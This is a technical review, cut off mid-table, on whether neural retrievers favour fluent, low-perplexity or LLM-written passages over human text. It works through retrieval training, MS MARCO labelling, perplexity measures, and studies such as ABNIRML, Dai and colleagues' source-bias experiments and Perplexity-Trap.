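# Do neural retrievers reward fluent text instead of relevant text?

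## How neural retrievers learn from relevance labels, and what perplexity measures

A retriever is the part of a search system that picks, from a large collection, the documents most likely to answer a query. Many retrievers are now neural networks trained on pairs of a query and a passage that a person marked as answering it. The network scores every passage, and the system returns the passages in order of score. The score should track relevance, meaning whether the passage answers the query, but several research groups have found that it also tracks the style of the prose.

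Take the query "how long to boil a hard egg" and these two passages:

> Keep an egg in boiling water for ten minutes and it will be hard.

> An egg, it will be hard, and for ten minutes keep in boiling water.

Suppose two passages contain the same fourteen words and give the same answer, but the first reads smoothly and the second reads like a bad translation. If only relevance counts, neither should rank higher, though a person searching would probably rather read the first. But a retriever that ranks the smoother of two equally relevant passages higher may also rank a smooth passage with a worse answer above a rough one with a better answer. Whether neural retrievers do this, and why, depends on how they are built and trained.

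### Three ways to score a passage

Before neural retrievers the usual tool was BM25, a formula that counts matching words and learns nothing from labels. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, write it as

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\log\frac{N-\text{df}(w)+0.5}{\text{df}(w)+0.5}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,\text{tf}(w,d)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)+\text{tf}(w,d)}$$

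The sum runs over the words $w$ of the query $q$. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $\text{df}(w)$ is the number that contain $w$, and $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in document $d$. The document's length is $|d|$, the average length is avgdl, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants tuned by hand. The first factor gives rare words more weight. The second grows with $\text{tf}(w,d)$ but levels off, and it is smaller for longer documents. The formula doesn't use word order, so the two egg passages get the same score.

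The standard neural retriever is a bi-encoder. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple one. One network, $E_Q$, turns the query into a vector (here, a list of 768 numbers), and a second network, $E_D$, does the same for the document. The document's score is the dot product of the two vectors, computed by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

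$$s(q,d)=E_Q(q)\cdot E_D(d)$$

The document network never reads the query, so an operator can compute all the document vectors in advance, 21 million of them in that paper, and answer a query by finding the ones closest to the query's vector. The vectors can also bring together texts that use different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is answered by a sentence about the actor who played the "villain" Sauron. That match adds nothing to a BM25 score. However, nobody can tell just by looking at a vector what its entries stand for. Word order, tone and grammar can all affect them, so the egg passages will almost never get the same score.

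A re-ranker, also known as a cross-encoder, reads the query and the document together and outputs a single score. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, describe this design as more capable but too slow to run over a whole collection. Search systems therefore use a faster first stage to pick a short list, which the re-ranker then reorders. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested both stages, with re-rankers reordering the top 100 hits from BM25. They coined the term "source bias" for the tendency to rank passages written by a large language model (LLM) above human-written passages with the same meaning.

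### From language model to retriever

Nearly all of these networks start out as language models. BERT, the usual starting point, learned by masked language modelling, in which developers hide words in ordinary text and train the network to fill them in. Queries and relevance enter only during fine-tuning, when developers continue the training on labelled pairs of query and passage.

The retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues outperformed BM25 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, after fine-tuning on only 1,000 labelled pairs. With about 59,000 pairs, it placed an answer among the top 20 passages for 78.4% of test questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. A network that needs so few labels must have learned much of what it uses in pre-training. This is one reason researchers disagree about whether pre-training or fine-tuning teaches retrievers to favour fluent text.

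Some retrievers train first on text without human relevance labels, and then on labelled data. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) uses two of these, Contriever and E5. Contriever's first stage uses Wikipedia and web crawls, and E5's uses pairs of texts mined from the web. Researchers can therefore test either one as a working retriever before it trains on any labels. ANCE and TAS-B, two other retrievers that recur in this literature, typically go straight from BERT to labelled data, so they have no equivalent intermediate version to test.

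The training objective is usually a contrastive loss by the name of InfoNCE. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, give it for a single query in this form, with the notation slightly shortened here:

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp\left(s(q,d^+)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{d\in S}\exp\left(s(q,d)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $d^+$ is the positive (the document labelled relevant to the query), and $S$ is the set of candidates, which contains the positive and some negatives (documents treated as not relevant during training). The retriever gives each document a score $s(q,d)$, and $\exp$ turns each score into a positive number. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that the developer picks; a smaller value increases the effect of a given gap in scores. The fraction is the positive's share of the total across all candidates. The loss is close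 to 0 when this share is close to 1, and grows as the share shrinks.

Suppose the positive scores 3, two negatives score 1 and 0, and $\tau$ is 1. The three exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the positive's share is 20.1/23.8, or 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the negative that scored 1 is replaced by one that scores 3, the positive's share falls to 0.49 and the loss rises to 0.72. At $\tau=1$, the slope of the loss with respect to a negative's score equals that negative's share, which was 0.11 for the original negative and is 0.49 for its replacement. Training therefore pushes down most strongly on the scores of the highest-scoring negatives. The loss depends only on the scores, so a surface feature that widens the gap between the positive and the negatives lowers the loss just as a better understanding of the question would.

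### Where the negatives come from

Training proceeds in batches. If a batch holds $B$ queries, each with its positive, the other $B-1$ positives can serve as negatives for any one query with almost no extra computation. These are called in-batch negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues used batches of 128, which gives each query 127 of them. Most are easy to distinguish from the positive because they cover unrelated topics, such as tax law when the query is about eggs. Every in-batch negative is also a passage that somebody labelled as an answer to another query.

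Hard negatives are passages picked because they look similar to the query. One way to mine them with little compute is to run BM25 once, before training, and take top results that carry no label. Karpukhin and colleagues got their best retriever by adding one such passage per query to the in-batch negatives. ANCE instead re-indexes the collection at intervals during training, using the current version of the retriever, and takes the unlabelled passages that now score highest. Wischounig and colleagues measured the gain on the MS MARCO benchmark by averaging, over queries, one divided by the rank of the labelled passage (zero if it falls outside the top ten). The average was 0.261 with in-batch negatives alone, 0.299 with BM25 negatives and 0.330 with ANCE.

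This training assumes by default that unlabelled passages are irrelevant, as Karpukhin and colleagues state explicitly. The reliability of this assumption depends on the people who did the labelling.

### What an MS MARCO label records

Most of the retrievers in this debate learned from MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million web passages and roughly half a million training queries from Bing's search logs. It began as a reading comprehension dataset, and its relevance labels are close to a by-product. According to *MS MARCO* (2016), Bing fetched ten passages for a query, a human editor wrote an answer, and the passage the editor used was marked "selected". Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* that editors saw the ten passages as a set and were not required to mark every passage that contained an answer. It seems they were not encouraged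 to look for the best one either.

*The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) notes that each passage is in the collection because Bing retrieved it for one of the queries. An unlabelled passage is therefore usually one that a search engine returned as a plausible answer and an editor did not use, rather than random web text.

So labels are scarce and plausible answers are plentiful. Qu and colleagues count 1.1 labelled passages per query. When they read through top-ranked passages without a label, they judged 70% of them to be relevant after all. Arabzadeh and colleagues ran a larger check on the 6,980 queries of the development set, 94% of which have exactly one labelled passage. Their neural ranker put some other passage first for 5,112 of the queries. Crowdsourced workers then compared that passage with the labelled one, side by side, and preferred the unlabelled one in 2,996 cases, or 59%. (Workers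 were choosing the passage they liked better, so the figure mixes the quality of the answers with whatever readability did to their choices.)

Mining hard negatives from such a collection penalizes the retriever for finding good answers. Qu and colleagues run a re-ranker over the mined passages and keep as negatives only those it scores as irrelevant with high confidence. This improves accuracy, but the loss still separates passages that an editor used from passages that no editor used, and those two groups could differ in ways other than relevance.

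### Perplexity, and why it is not fluency

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compute it with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as

$$\text{PPL}(d)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the tokens of the text (words or pieces of words) and $p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token after reading the ones before it.

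For example, a model might give the four words in "eggs boil in water" probabilities of 1/64, 1/16, 1/2 and 1/2. The product is 1/4096, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 4096, which is 8. A text in which every word was one of eight equally likely options would have the same perplexity. If the same words were in the order "in water eggs boil", the probabilities might be 1/16, 1/64, 1/128 and 1/8, which multiply to 1/1,048,576 and give a perplexity of 32, four times as high.

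BERT can't supply these probabilities directly, because it was trained to fill a gap using the words on both sides. Dai and colleagues therefore use a masked version of perplexity, in which they hide one token at a time and take its probability given all the other tokens. They also leave off the final exponential, so the value they label PPL is the logarithm of perplexity, and a perplexity of 8 would appear as 2.08.

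The masked version of perplexity differs from the left-to-right version in more than scale. When a sentence starts with "San Francisco", a model reading left to right has little reason to expect "San", so that word adds a lot to the total. A masked model predicts each word with all the others visible, so it can use "Francisco" to predict "San" and "San" to predict "Francisco", and the whole name adds almost nothing. Text full of names and set phrases can therefore look ordinary on the left-to-right measure and very predictable on the masked one. Results also depend on which model makes the predictions and what it was trained on. Two papers that reach opposite conclusions about perplexity may have measured different quantities.

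Fluency, unlike perplexity, is how natural and grammatical a text reads to a person. Fluent text often has low perplexity, but a text can have either one without the other. A sentence pasted ten times in a row is terrible prose, but it becomes very predictable by the third copy. A well-written paragraph about an obscure enzyme can have high perplexity because its terms are rare.

Dai and colleagues have some evidence of such a gap. They had an LLM rewrite human-written passages, and on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, the rewrites had clearly lower masked perplexity under BERT than the originals. Yet when annotators compared 50 pairs from each of two datasets without knowing which text was which, the majority verdict on quality was "equal" for 86% of the SciFact pairs and 90% of the others. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, because the annotators were the researchers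 and their colleagues, the question combined fluency with coherence and density of information, and all three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the "equal" verdicts for SciFact. Still, if the rewrites had been much more fluent, at least some of the annotators should have noticed.

### Shortcuts and artifacts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to record. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues grouped many such cases under the name shortcut learning. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a large dataset for this task, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction". Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning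 the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high among examples with the word as among those without it. A classifier can score well by relying on "never" and then fail on a pair of sentences that contain the word but agree.

Ravuru and Srivastava argue that a correlation in the data does not show that a trained model uses it, a point that also matters in the debate about retrievers. To test whether a model uses a correlated feature, they remove the feature from an example without changing the meaning and check whether the prediction changes. Of ten correlated features, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, a close relative, on six.

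In retrieval, Huang, Bi and colleagues call a property of a passage an artifact if it is largely independent of the query and differs systematically between positive and negative passages. Low perplexity could be an artifact. An artifact in the training data becomes a shortcut only if the trained retriever relies on it.

### Two measures of source bias

Much of the evidence in this field comes from experiments with LLM-written text. Papers report the results in two units, both based on NDCG, the usual score for a ranked list. NDCG gives a relevant document at rank $i$ a credit of $1/\log_2(1+i)$, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 3. It adds up the credits and divides the sum by the highest total any ordering could reach. NDCG@5 counts only the top five ranks. Papers average the score over queries and often multiply it by 100.

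Dai and colleagues put each human-written passage and its LLM rewrite into one collection, give both the same relevance label, and rank everything together. They then compute NDCG twice on the same list, once counting only the human-written passages as relevant and once only the LLM-written ones. The measure they call Relative Δ is the difference between the two scores divided by their mean:

$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}-\text{NDCG}_{\text{LLM}}}{\tfrac12\left(\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}+\text{NDCG}_{\text{LLM}}\right)}\times100\%$$

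A negative Relative Δ means that LLM-written text ranks higher. For ANCE on SciFact, NDCG@1 was 15.3 for human text and 24.7 for LLM text. The difference, −9.4, is −47.0% of the mean, 20.0, so Relative Δ is −47.0. A relevant human passage came first for about 46 of the 300 test queries, a relevant LLM rewrite came first for about 74, and neither came first for the other 180.

Those 180 queries don't affect the result, which makes Relative Δ very sensitive when a retriever performs poorly. Scores of 1 and 3 give −100, while scores of 41 and 43 give −4.8, though both pairs differ by two points. Xion and Nejdl print the formula without the ½, which would make the ANCE figure −23.5, but their tables show −47.0 and so follow the original definition.

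Huang, Chen and colleagues object to building the measure on relevance labels at all, because the labels are incomplete. They give a made-up list of ten results in which human-written documents hold ranks 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The top two have no labels, and the relevant LLM documents sit at ranks 3 and 4. Credits from the labelled documents then come to 0.68 for human text and 0.93 for LLM text, which looks like a preference for the LLM even though human text fills most of the list and both of the top places. Their alternative, NDSR (normalized discounted source ratio), ignores relevance and asks what share of the top ranks each source holds, with the same discount for position as NDCG:

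$$\text{NDSR}_c@k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{source}(d_i)=c]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

$$\Delta\text{NDSR}@k=\text{NDSR}_{\text{human}}@k-\text{NDSR}_{\text{LLM}}@k$$

The source $c$ is either human or LLM, $d_i$ is the document at rank $i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the document comes from source $c$ and 0 otherwise. ΔNDSR ranges from −1, when every document is LLM-written, to +1, when every document is human-written. For the made-up list of ten, it is +0.31.

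With $k=5$ the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, and they sum to 2.95. If LLM passages hold ranks 1, 3 and 5, their share is 1.89/2.95, or 0.64. Human passages at ranks 2 and 4 have the remaining 0.36, and ΔNDSR@5 is about −0.28. Two sources that strictly alternate will always give the larger share to whichever comes first, so the measure is meaningful only when averaged over many queries. It also counts an off-topic LLM passage in the top five exactly as it counts a relevant one, so it can register a preference among documents that no searcher wanted.

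## Early tests of whether rankers prefer fluent and machine-written text

The experiments that first showed rankers preferring fluent or machine-written text date from 2020 to 2025. Most tested rankers about the size of BERT, and the machine-written text came from models such as Llama 2 and early versions of ChatGPT. These systems are now outdated, but any explanation of the preferences still has to fit the results.

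### Corrected sentences and shuffled words

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *ABNIRML*, tested ranking models on pairs of texts. Each sample has a query $q$ and two documents, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ mainly in one property, such as fluency. The ranker scores both, and the sample counts as

$$\text{eff}(q,d_1,d_2)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } s(q,d_1)-s(q,d_2)>\delta\\ -1 & \text{if } s(q,d_1)-s(q,d_2)<-\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

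The result of a test is the average over all its samples, ranging from −1, when $d_2$ always wins, to +1, when $d_1$ always wins. Rankers score on different scales, so the researchers set each ranker's threshold $\delta$ to the median score gap between neighbouring results in its top ten. A difference larger than $\delta$ would move a document past its neighbour at least half the time. An average near 0 can mean that most pairs fell below the threshold, or that wins and losses cancelled out.

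The fluency experiment used JFLEG, a collection of sentences from English-language tests. Four fluent speakers corrected each faulty sentence so that it sounded natural. The corrected sentence is $d_1$, the faulty one is $d_2$, and the query is a noun phrase that occurs in both. EPIC, a BERT-based ranker that represents a text as a weight for each word in its vocabulary, scored +0.19. A BERT re-ranker scored +0.10, and a re-ranker built on T5, another pre-trained language model, scored +0.12. BM25 scored +0.03.

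These effects are modest. For EPIC, 3,124 of the 5,069 pairs fell within the threshold, so the correction usually made no meaningful difference. The average of +0.19 implies that the corrected sentence won about 1,450 of the other 1,945 pairs, or about three in four, and the faulty one won about 490.

In the journal version of *ABNIRML*, MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2022) set the thresholds on different data, added more models and got slightly different numbers. The new models included ANCE, ColBERT (which keeps one vector per token instead of one per passage) and SBERT, a bi-encoder trained to judge whether sentences mean the same thing, without relevance labels.

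| Model | Corrected over faulty sentence | Same, with correct spelling in both | Shuffled over original words | Formal over informal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +0.03 | +0.01* | 0.00* | −0.03 |
| SBERT | 0.00* | −0.03* | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| BERT re-ranker | +0.10 | +0.07 | −0.38 | −0.05 |
| T5-base re-ranker | +0.14 | +0.14 | −0.65 | +0.01* |
| T5-large re-ranker | +0.07 | +0.13 | −0.76 | +0.15 |
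| ANCE | +0.17 | +0.09 | −0.40 | +0.05* |
| EPIC | +0.22 | +0.20 | −0.76 | +0.16 |
| ColBERT | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.76 | −0.07 |

An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant. For ANCE, the preference for corrected sentences drops by about half when both versions are spelled correctly, so part of that preference probably comes from misspelled words. For EPIC and T5-base, the preference hardly changes.

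Shuffling a passage's words has a far larger effect than correcting a learner's sentence, but it destroys meaning along with fluency, and a ranker should lower the score of a passage that no longer states the answer. The 2020 results allow a rough check because they separate relevant passages from those that are off-topic or merely on topic. The BERT re-ranker scored −0.66 on the relevant passages and −0.28 on the others. The larger penalty for relevant passages suggests that the lost answer matters, but the other passages had little or no answer to lose, and their scores fell too. For EPIC the figures are −0.90 and −0.78, so losing the answer cannot explain most of its reaction to shuffling. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that lower fluency may be part of the cause.

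Shuffling barely affects SBERT, and the model has no significant preference for fluent sentences. MacAvaney and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to word order comes from training for relevance and isn't intrinsic to language models. This is suggestive, but SBERT is only one model, and its training may have made it ignore wording. It was trained on sentence pairs with similar meanings and on duplicate questions, which often require treating different phrasings as equal.

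Chance during training also affects these numbers. The researchers trained five copies of the BERT re-ranker and five of EPIC with different random seeds. On tests built from borrowed datasets, which include the fluency test, scores varied between copies with an average standard deviation of about 0.09. The BERT re-ranker's +0.10 is about one standard deviation from zero, so another training run might produce a ranker with almost no preference. EPIC's +0.22 is more than two standard deviations from zero, so its preference is less likely to disappear in another run.

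Fluency is also only one way that wording affects scores. When the researchers compared pairs of paraphrases from a news corpus, ANCE gave the two versions meaningfully different scores 90% of the time. Most of that sensitivity must come from differences other than fluency, such as word choice and length.

### Formality, and two early guesses at the cause

To test formality, the researchers used sentences from Yahoo Answers that annotators had rewritten to be more or less formal, with the original question as the query. In the 2020 results, EPIC and T5 each scored +0.10 in favour of formal text, while the BERT re-ranker scored −0.05. Scores also varied by topic. EPIC scored +0.22 on questions about entertainment and 0.00 on questions about family and relationships, where the BERT re-ranker favoured informal text at −0.13.

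MacAvaney and colleagues offered two possible reasons for an effect of style. Annotators may be more likely to select formally written answers, which would put the preference into the relevance labels. Or the preference may come from pre-training, since BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, which are more formal than most text online. The 2020 paper did not test either idea, but later researchers developed them into the competing explanations of the preference for fluent text.

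The formality scores are hard to explain with a simple version of either idea. EPIC and the BERT re-ranker start from the same pre-trained BERT and train on MS MARCO, yet in 2022 one scored +0.16 and the other −0.05. Pre-training and labels together therefore don't determine even the direction of the preference. The way a model combines query and document, the random seed, or both must also matter. SBERT also starts from a pre-trained language model, but it favours informal text, with a score of −0.15.

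### The same passages before and after an LLM rewrite

ABNIRML compared texts that people had written or corrected. Dai and colleagues compared human-written texts with LLM rewrites of them. They started from two collections that predate the spread of LLM text: 5,183 scientific abstracts from SciFact and 109,739 Wikipedia passages from NQ320K, a version of Natural Questions. Llama 2 rewrote every text in both, and ChatGPT rewrote only SciFact because of the cost. The prompt contained only the instruction "Please rewrite the following text" and the passage, so the LLMs could not tailor their rewrites to the queries.

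Giving each rewrite the relevance label of its original is fair only if the meaning survives, so the researchers checked whether it did. When they used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the texts into vectors, most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means that the vectors point the same way). In the blind comparison of text quality, annotators also judged relevance, and by majority vote called the two versions equally relevant to the query in 100% of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the others. The wording changed more than the meaning, with a typical SciFact rewrite keeping about 80% of the original's vocabulary and a typical NQ320K rewrite about 60%. The NQ320K rewrites were also about an eighth shorter, which could matter if a retriever favours short passages.

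The retrievers then searched the mixed collections. The Relative Δ values below are for the Llama 2 rewrites and count only the first result for each query. At that rank, the LLM version's share of the queries for which a relevant passage came first is 50% minus a quarter of Relative Δ.

| Model | SciFact: Relative Δ | SciFact: LLM share | NQ320K: Relative Δ | NQ320K: LLM share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
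| BM25 | +23.9 | 44% | +16.5 | 46% |
| ANCE | −47.0 | 62% | −26.9 | 57% |
| BERM (bi-encoder) | −37.0 | 59% | −51.8 | 63% |
| TAS-B | −45.3 | 61% | −7.1 | 52% |
| Contriever | −25.5 | 56% | −22.6 | 56% |
| MiniLM (re-ranker) | −42.2 | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| monoT5 (re-ranker) | −67.3 | 67% | not tested | not tested |

A Relative Δ of −47 amounts to a 62–38 split, which is a smaller gap than it may sound. The size of the preference also depends heavily on the collection, as the TAS-B results show. The preference shrinks when the measure covers more of the top results, because the two versions of a passage often rank close together and both can fit in the top five. For ANCE on SciFact, Relative Δ is −47.0 at rank 1 and −14.2 for the top five.

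BM25 supplied the re-rankers' candidates and put the human version first more often, but the re-rankers reversed that order. With ChatGPT's rewrites of SciFact, BM25 had no preference at rank 1, while MiniLM favoured the ChatGPT versions by 64.4 points and monoT5 by 59.4. All four bi-encoders also favoured them, by 22 to 33 points.

ANCE ranked a relevant passage first for only about 120 of the SciFact queries. If each of those were a fair coin toss between the two versions, Relative Δ would have a standard error of about 18 points, so small differences between models on SciFact mean little. The evidence that retrievers favour LLM text is much stronger. Dai and colleagues repeated the SciFact test on the same four bi-encoders with nine other instructions, such as "simplify the given passage while keeping the main ideas". Of the 36 results, 35 favoured the LLM text, with values from −1.4 to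 −71.1, and one was exactly zero. No instruction produced the strongest bias in every retriever.

Huang, Chen and colleagues cite other studies that also found source bias in neural retrievers, including Cocktail, a general benchmark of mixed human and LLM text that Dai's group published in 2024. They also cite a study in which systems that retrieve images for a text query favoured AI-generated images. In their 2024 survey, *Bias and Unfairness in Information Retrieval Systems*, Dai, Xu and colleagues add that the bias grows when LLM-generated content enters a retriever's training data.

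### Is LLM text simply easier to match?

Dai and colleagues suggest that the bias toward LLM-written text comes from how LLMs condense information. An LLM, in their explanation, keeps a passage's essential content and drops incidental detail, so its text has a more focused meaning and less noise. They also propose a training penalty to counter the bias.

This explanation is plausible for a bi-encoder, which has to fit a whole passage into one vector. Suppose a passage's main topic and side topics correspond to perpendicular directions. If its vector has length 1 and a component of 0.8 along the main topic, the side-topic component is 0.6, and a query purely about the main topic gives the passage a score of 0.8. If a rewrite reduces the side-topic component to about 0.44, the main-topic component and the score both rise to 0.9, even though the answer hasn't changed. The same rewrite would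 raise the passage's BM25 score only a little.

The researchers tested this explanation with singular value decomposition. They turned every SciFact text into a vector with the OpenAI embedding model and stacked the vectors of each corpus into a matrix. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the vectors as a whole extend along it. The researchers treat directions with large values as main topics and those with small values as noise. The largest values were larger for the LLM-written corpora and the smallest were smaller, as the explanation predicts.

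But the same pattern appears whenever the passages in a corpus become more alike. In a corpus of two passages whose vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, the squares of the singular values are $1+c$ and $1-c$. If a rewrite raises $c$ from 0.7 to 0.8, the larger square grows from 1.7 to 1.8 and the smaller shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, whether or not either passage has become clearer. A single LLM that rewrites a whole corpus in its own style could easily have this effect, so the analysis does not establish that individual passages are more focused.

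In the same paper, Dai and colleagues also ran the retrievers on each source separately, to check the labels. This is a more direct test, because if LLM passages are easier to match, a collection made up only of LLM passages should be easier to search. On NQ320K, all four bi-encoders did slightly worse on the LLM collection. ANCE's NDCG@1 was 49.3 on the LLM collection and 50.6 on the human one, yet ANCE favoured the LLM versions when the two were mixed. On SciFact, three of the four did slightly better on the LLM collection.

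A general bonus for LLM-like text would fit these results better than the compression account. If every LLM passage gets the same extra 0.1 points, relevant or not, the order within an all-LLM collection doesn't change, and the bonus affects rankings only when the collection also contains human passages. The evidence isn't decisive, because the rewrites may have lost details that some queries needed, which would hide a gain from clearer prose. Still, under the compression account, LLM text should have an advantage in both settings, and on the larger collection it has one only when mixed with human text.

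The researchers' second piece of evidence is the lower masked perplexity of the SciFact rewrites under BERT, which they interpret as a sign that BERT-based retrievers understand this text better. They also give a proof of when an LLM rewrite should have lower perplexity than its original. Write $h$ for the human text, $g$ for the rewrite, and $P_B$ and $P_H$ for log perplexity as measured by BERT and by a human reader. On average over possible rewrites,

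$$P_B(g)\;\le\;P_B(g\mid h)+\epsilon\;\le\;P_H(g\mid h)\;\le\;P_H(h)\;\le\;P_B(h)$$

The first step assumes that seeing the original lowers BERT's perplexity for the rewrite by at most $\epsilon$. The second assumes that the LLM's word choices are closer to BERT's predictions than to a human's, by a margin of at least $\epsilon$. The third assumes that a rewrite surprises someone who has just read the original no more than the original did. The fourth assumes that people predict human text at least as well as BERT does. The argument depends most on the second assumption. Dai and colleagues defend it on the grounds that BERT and LLMs share an architecture and similar pre-training, but they don't measure it. Even if all four assumptions hold, the proof covers only perplexity, not whether low perplexity raises a passage's rank.

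### BM25 follows the wording of the query

A simpler explanation for BM25's preference for human text is word choice. Huang, Chen and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite the documents in eight collections, and found that it tends to replace common words with more formal ones, such as "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically". A query containing "important" will then match that word in the human version but not in the rewrite. If this explains the preference, the preference should weaken when the queries also come from an LLM, so the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase them.

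The preference score covers the top 200 results and runs from −1 (LLM text favoured) to +1 (human text favoured). With human queries, BM25 favoured human text in all eight collections, with scores from +0.04 to +0.37. With rephrased queries, the score fell in every collection but went below zero in only three, and one of those scores, −0.002, was indistinguishable from zero. On ANTIQUE, a set of questions and answers from community forums, it fell from +0.37 to +0.01. On MS MARCO, it fell from +0.35 to +0.19, which still clearly favoured human text.

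Huang and colleagues back this up with a theorem for query likelihood, a related word-matching method. It scores a document by adding up $\log P(w\mid d)$ over the words of the query, where $P(w\mid d)$ is the probability of word $w$ under a simple model of the document's word frequencies. Let $P_Q$ be the distribution of words across all queries and $P_D$ the distribution across a collection. Averaged over queries and documents, the score satisfies

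$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]\;\le\;\sum_w P_Q(w)\log P_D(w)\;=\;-\text{KL}(P_Q\,\|\,P_D)+\sum_w P_Q(w)\log P_Q(w)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is 0 when they are identical. The last term depends only on the queries, so the collection whose vocabulary is closer to that of the queries has the higher ceiling. A higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a higher average score, so the theorem alone can't predict which source will score higher. In the experiments, however, the difference in KL divergence between the two sources correlated at 0.95 with BM25's preference across the eight collections and both kinds of query, and at 0.93 to 0.96 with the preferences of three other word-matching methods.

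The result also holds for text that an LLM wrote from scratch. BM25 favoured the human answers (+0.15) on questions that each had one human answer and one ChatGPT answer. The human answers were also closer to the questions in vocabulary.

The same mechanism can't explain the neural results. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, people wrote the queries, and BM25 ranked the human versions above the Llama 2 rewrites. Neural retrievers ranked the LLM versions higher for the same queries, so whatever makes them rank LLM text higher outweighs any advantage the human versions gain from sharing words with the queries.

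## The view that low perplexity itself raises relevance scores

Dai and colleagues found that LLM rewrites have lower masked perplexity than their human originals, but they didn't test whether the lower perplexity causes retrievers to rank the rewrites higher. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* that it does. In their account, when two passages have the same meaning, a retriever that starts from a pre-trained language model gives the more predictable one a higher score, whoever wrote it. The effect would then be older than LLMs. Retrievers would have learned it from human-written text, and it would have become noticeable only when text with clearly lower perplexity entered the collections.

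If low perplexity itself raises relevance scores, an edit that makes a passage more predictable and changes nothing else should raise its score. Otherwise, retrievers favour LLM text for some other reason, and low perplexity is merely common in such text.

### Rewriting the same passages at different temperatures

To vary perplexity while keeping the meaning fixed, Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite passages at six sampling temperatures between 0 and 1, with the same prompt that Dai and colleagues used. An LLM writes by drawing each word from a list of candidates with probabilities $p(w)$, and the temperature $T$ changes those probabilities to

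$$p_T(w)=\frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all candidate words $v$. If two candidates have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at $T=1$, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches 0, the LLM always picks the likeliest word. Lower temperatures therefore produce more predictable text.

The researchers measured masked perplexity with BERT, on the logarithmic scale that Dai and colleagues used. For each temperature, they averaged the relevant passages' perplexities and ANCE scores. The average score fell as average perplexity rose, with a correlation below −0.8 in each of three collections (−1 would be a perfectly straight falling line). TAS-B and Contriever gave similar results.

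Annotators checked whether the rewrites kept the meaning. For each collection and temperature, three people saw 20 queries, each with a human passage and its rewrite, and judged which passage was more relevant without knowing which was the rewrite. By majority vote, they judged the two equally relevant in 356 of the 360 cases and the rewrite more relevant in the other four, with no trend across temperatures.

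In this experiment, unlike in comparisons of human and LLM text, Llama 2 wrote every version, so a fixed difference between human and LLM writing can't produce the trend.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, though, because they are between averages. Suppose the average score falls by 0.001 with each step in temperature, while individual passages' scores vary around the average by 0.05. With thousands of passages at each temperature, the six averages could form an almost perfect line, but a single passage's perplexity would be almost useless for predicting its score. Xion and Nejdl object to corpus averages for this reason, and Huang, Bi and colleagues found correlations of only −0.021 to −0.033 across about 57.6 million individual query-passage pairs.

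Temperature also affects more than perplexity. At a high temperature, Llama 2 is more likely to replace a technical term with a loose synonym or drop a detail, and either change could lower the score. The annotators might not notice these changes, because they could give only three verdicts and a retriever can react to differences too small for a person to call one passage more relevant. Wang and colleagues accept that small changes in meaning remain and that these matter for a causal estimate, so they use a second method.

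### The causal graph

The second method starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The graph's six variables are the passage's source (human or LLM), its meaning, its perplexity, the query's meaning, the passage's true relevance to the query, and the retriever's score.

| Arrow | The reason Wang and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| Source → perplexity | LLM rewrites have lower perplexity than their originals. Sampling favours likely words, and LLM training loses some of the rarer patterns in human text. |
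| Passage meaning → perplexity | Some subjects are easier to predict. Everyday conversation has less specialised vocabulary than a research paper. |
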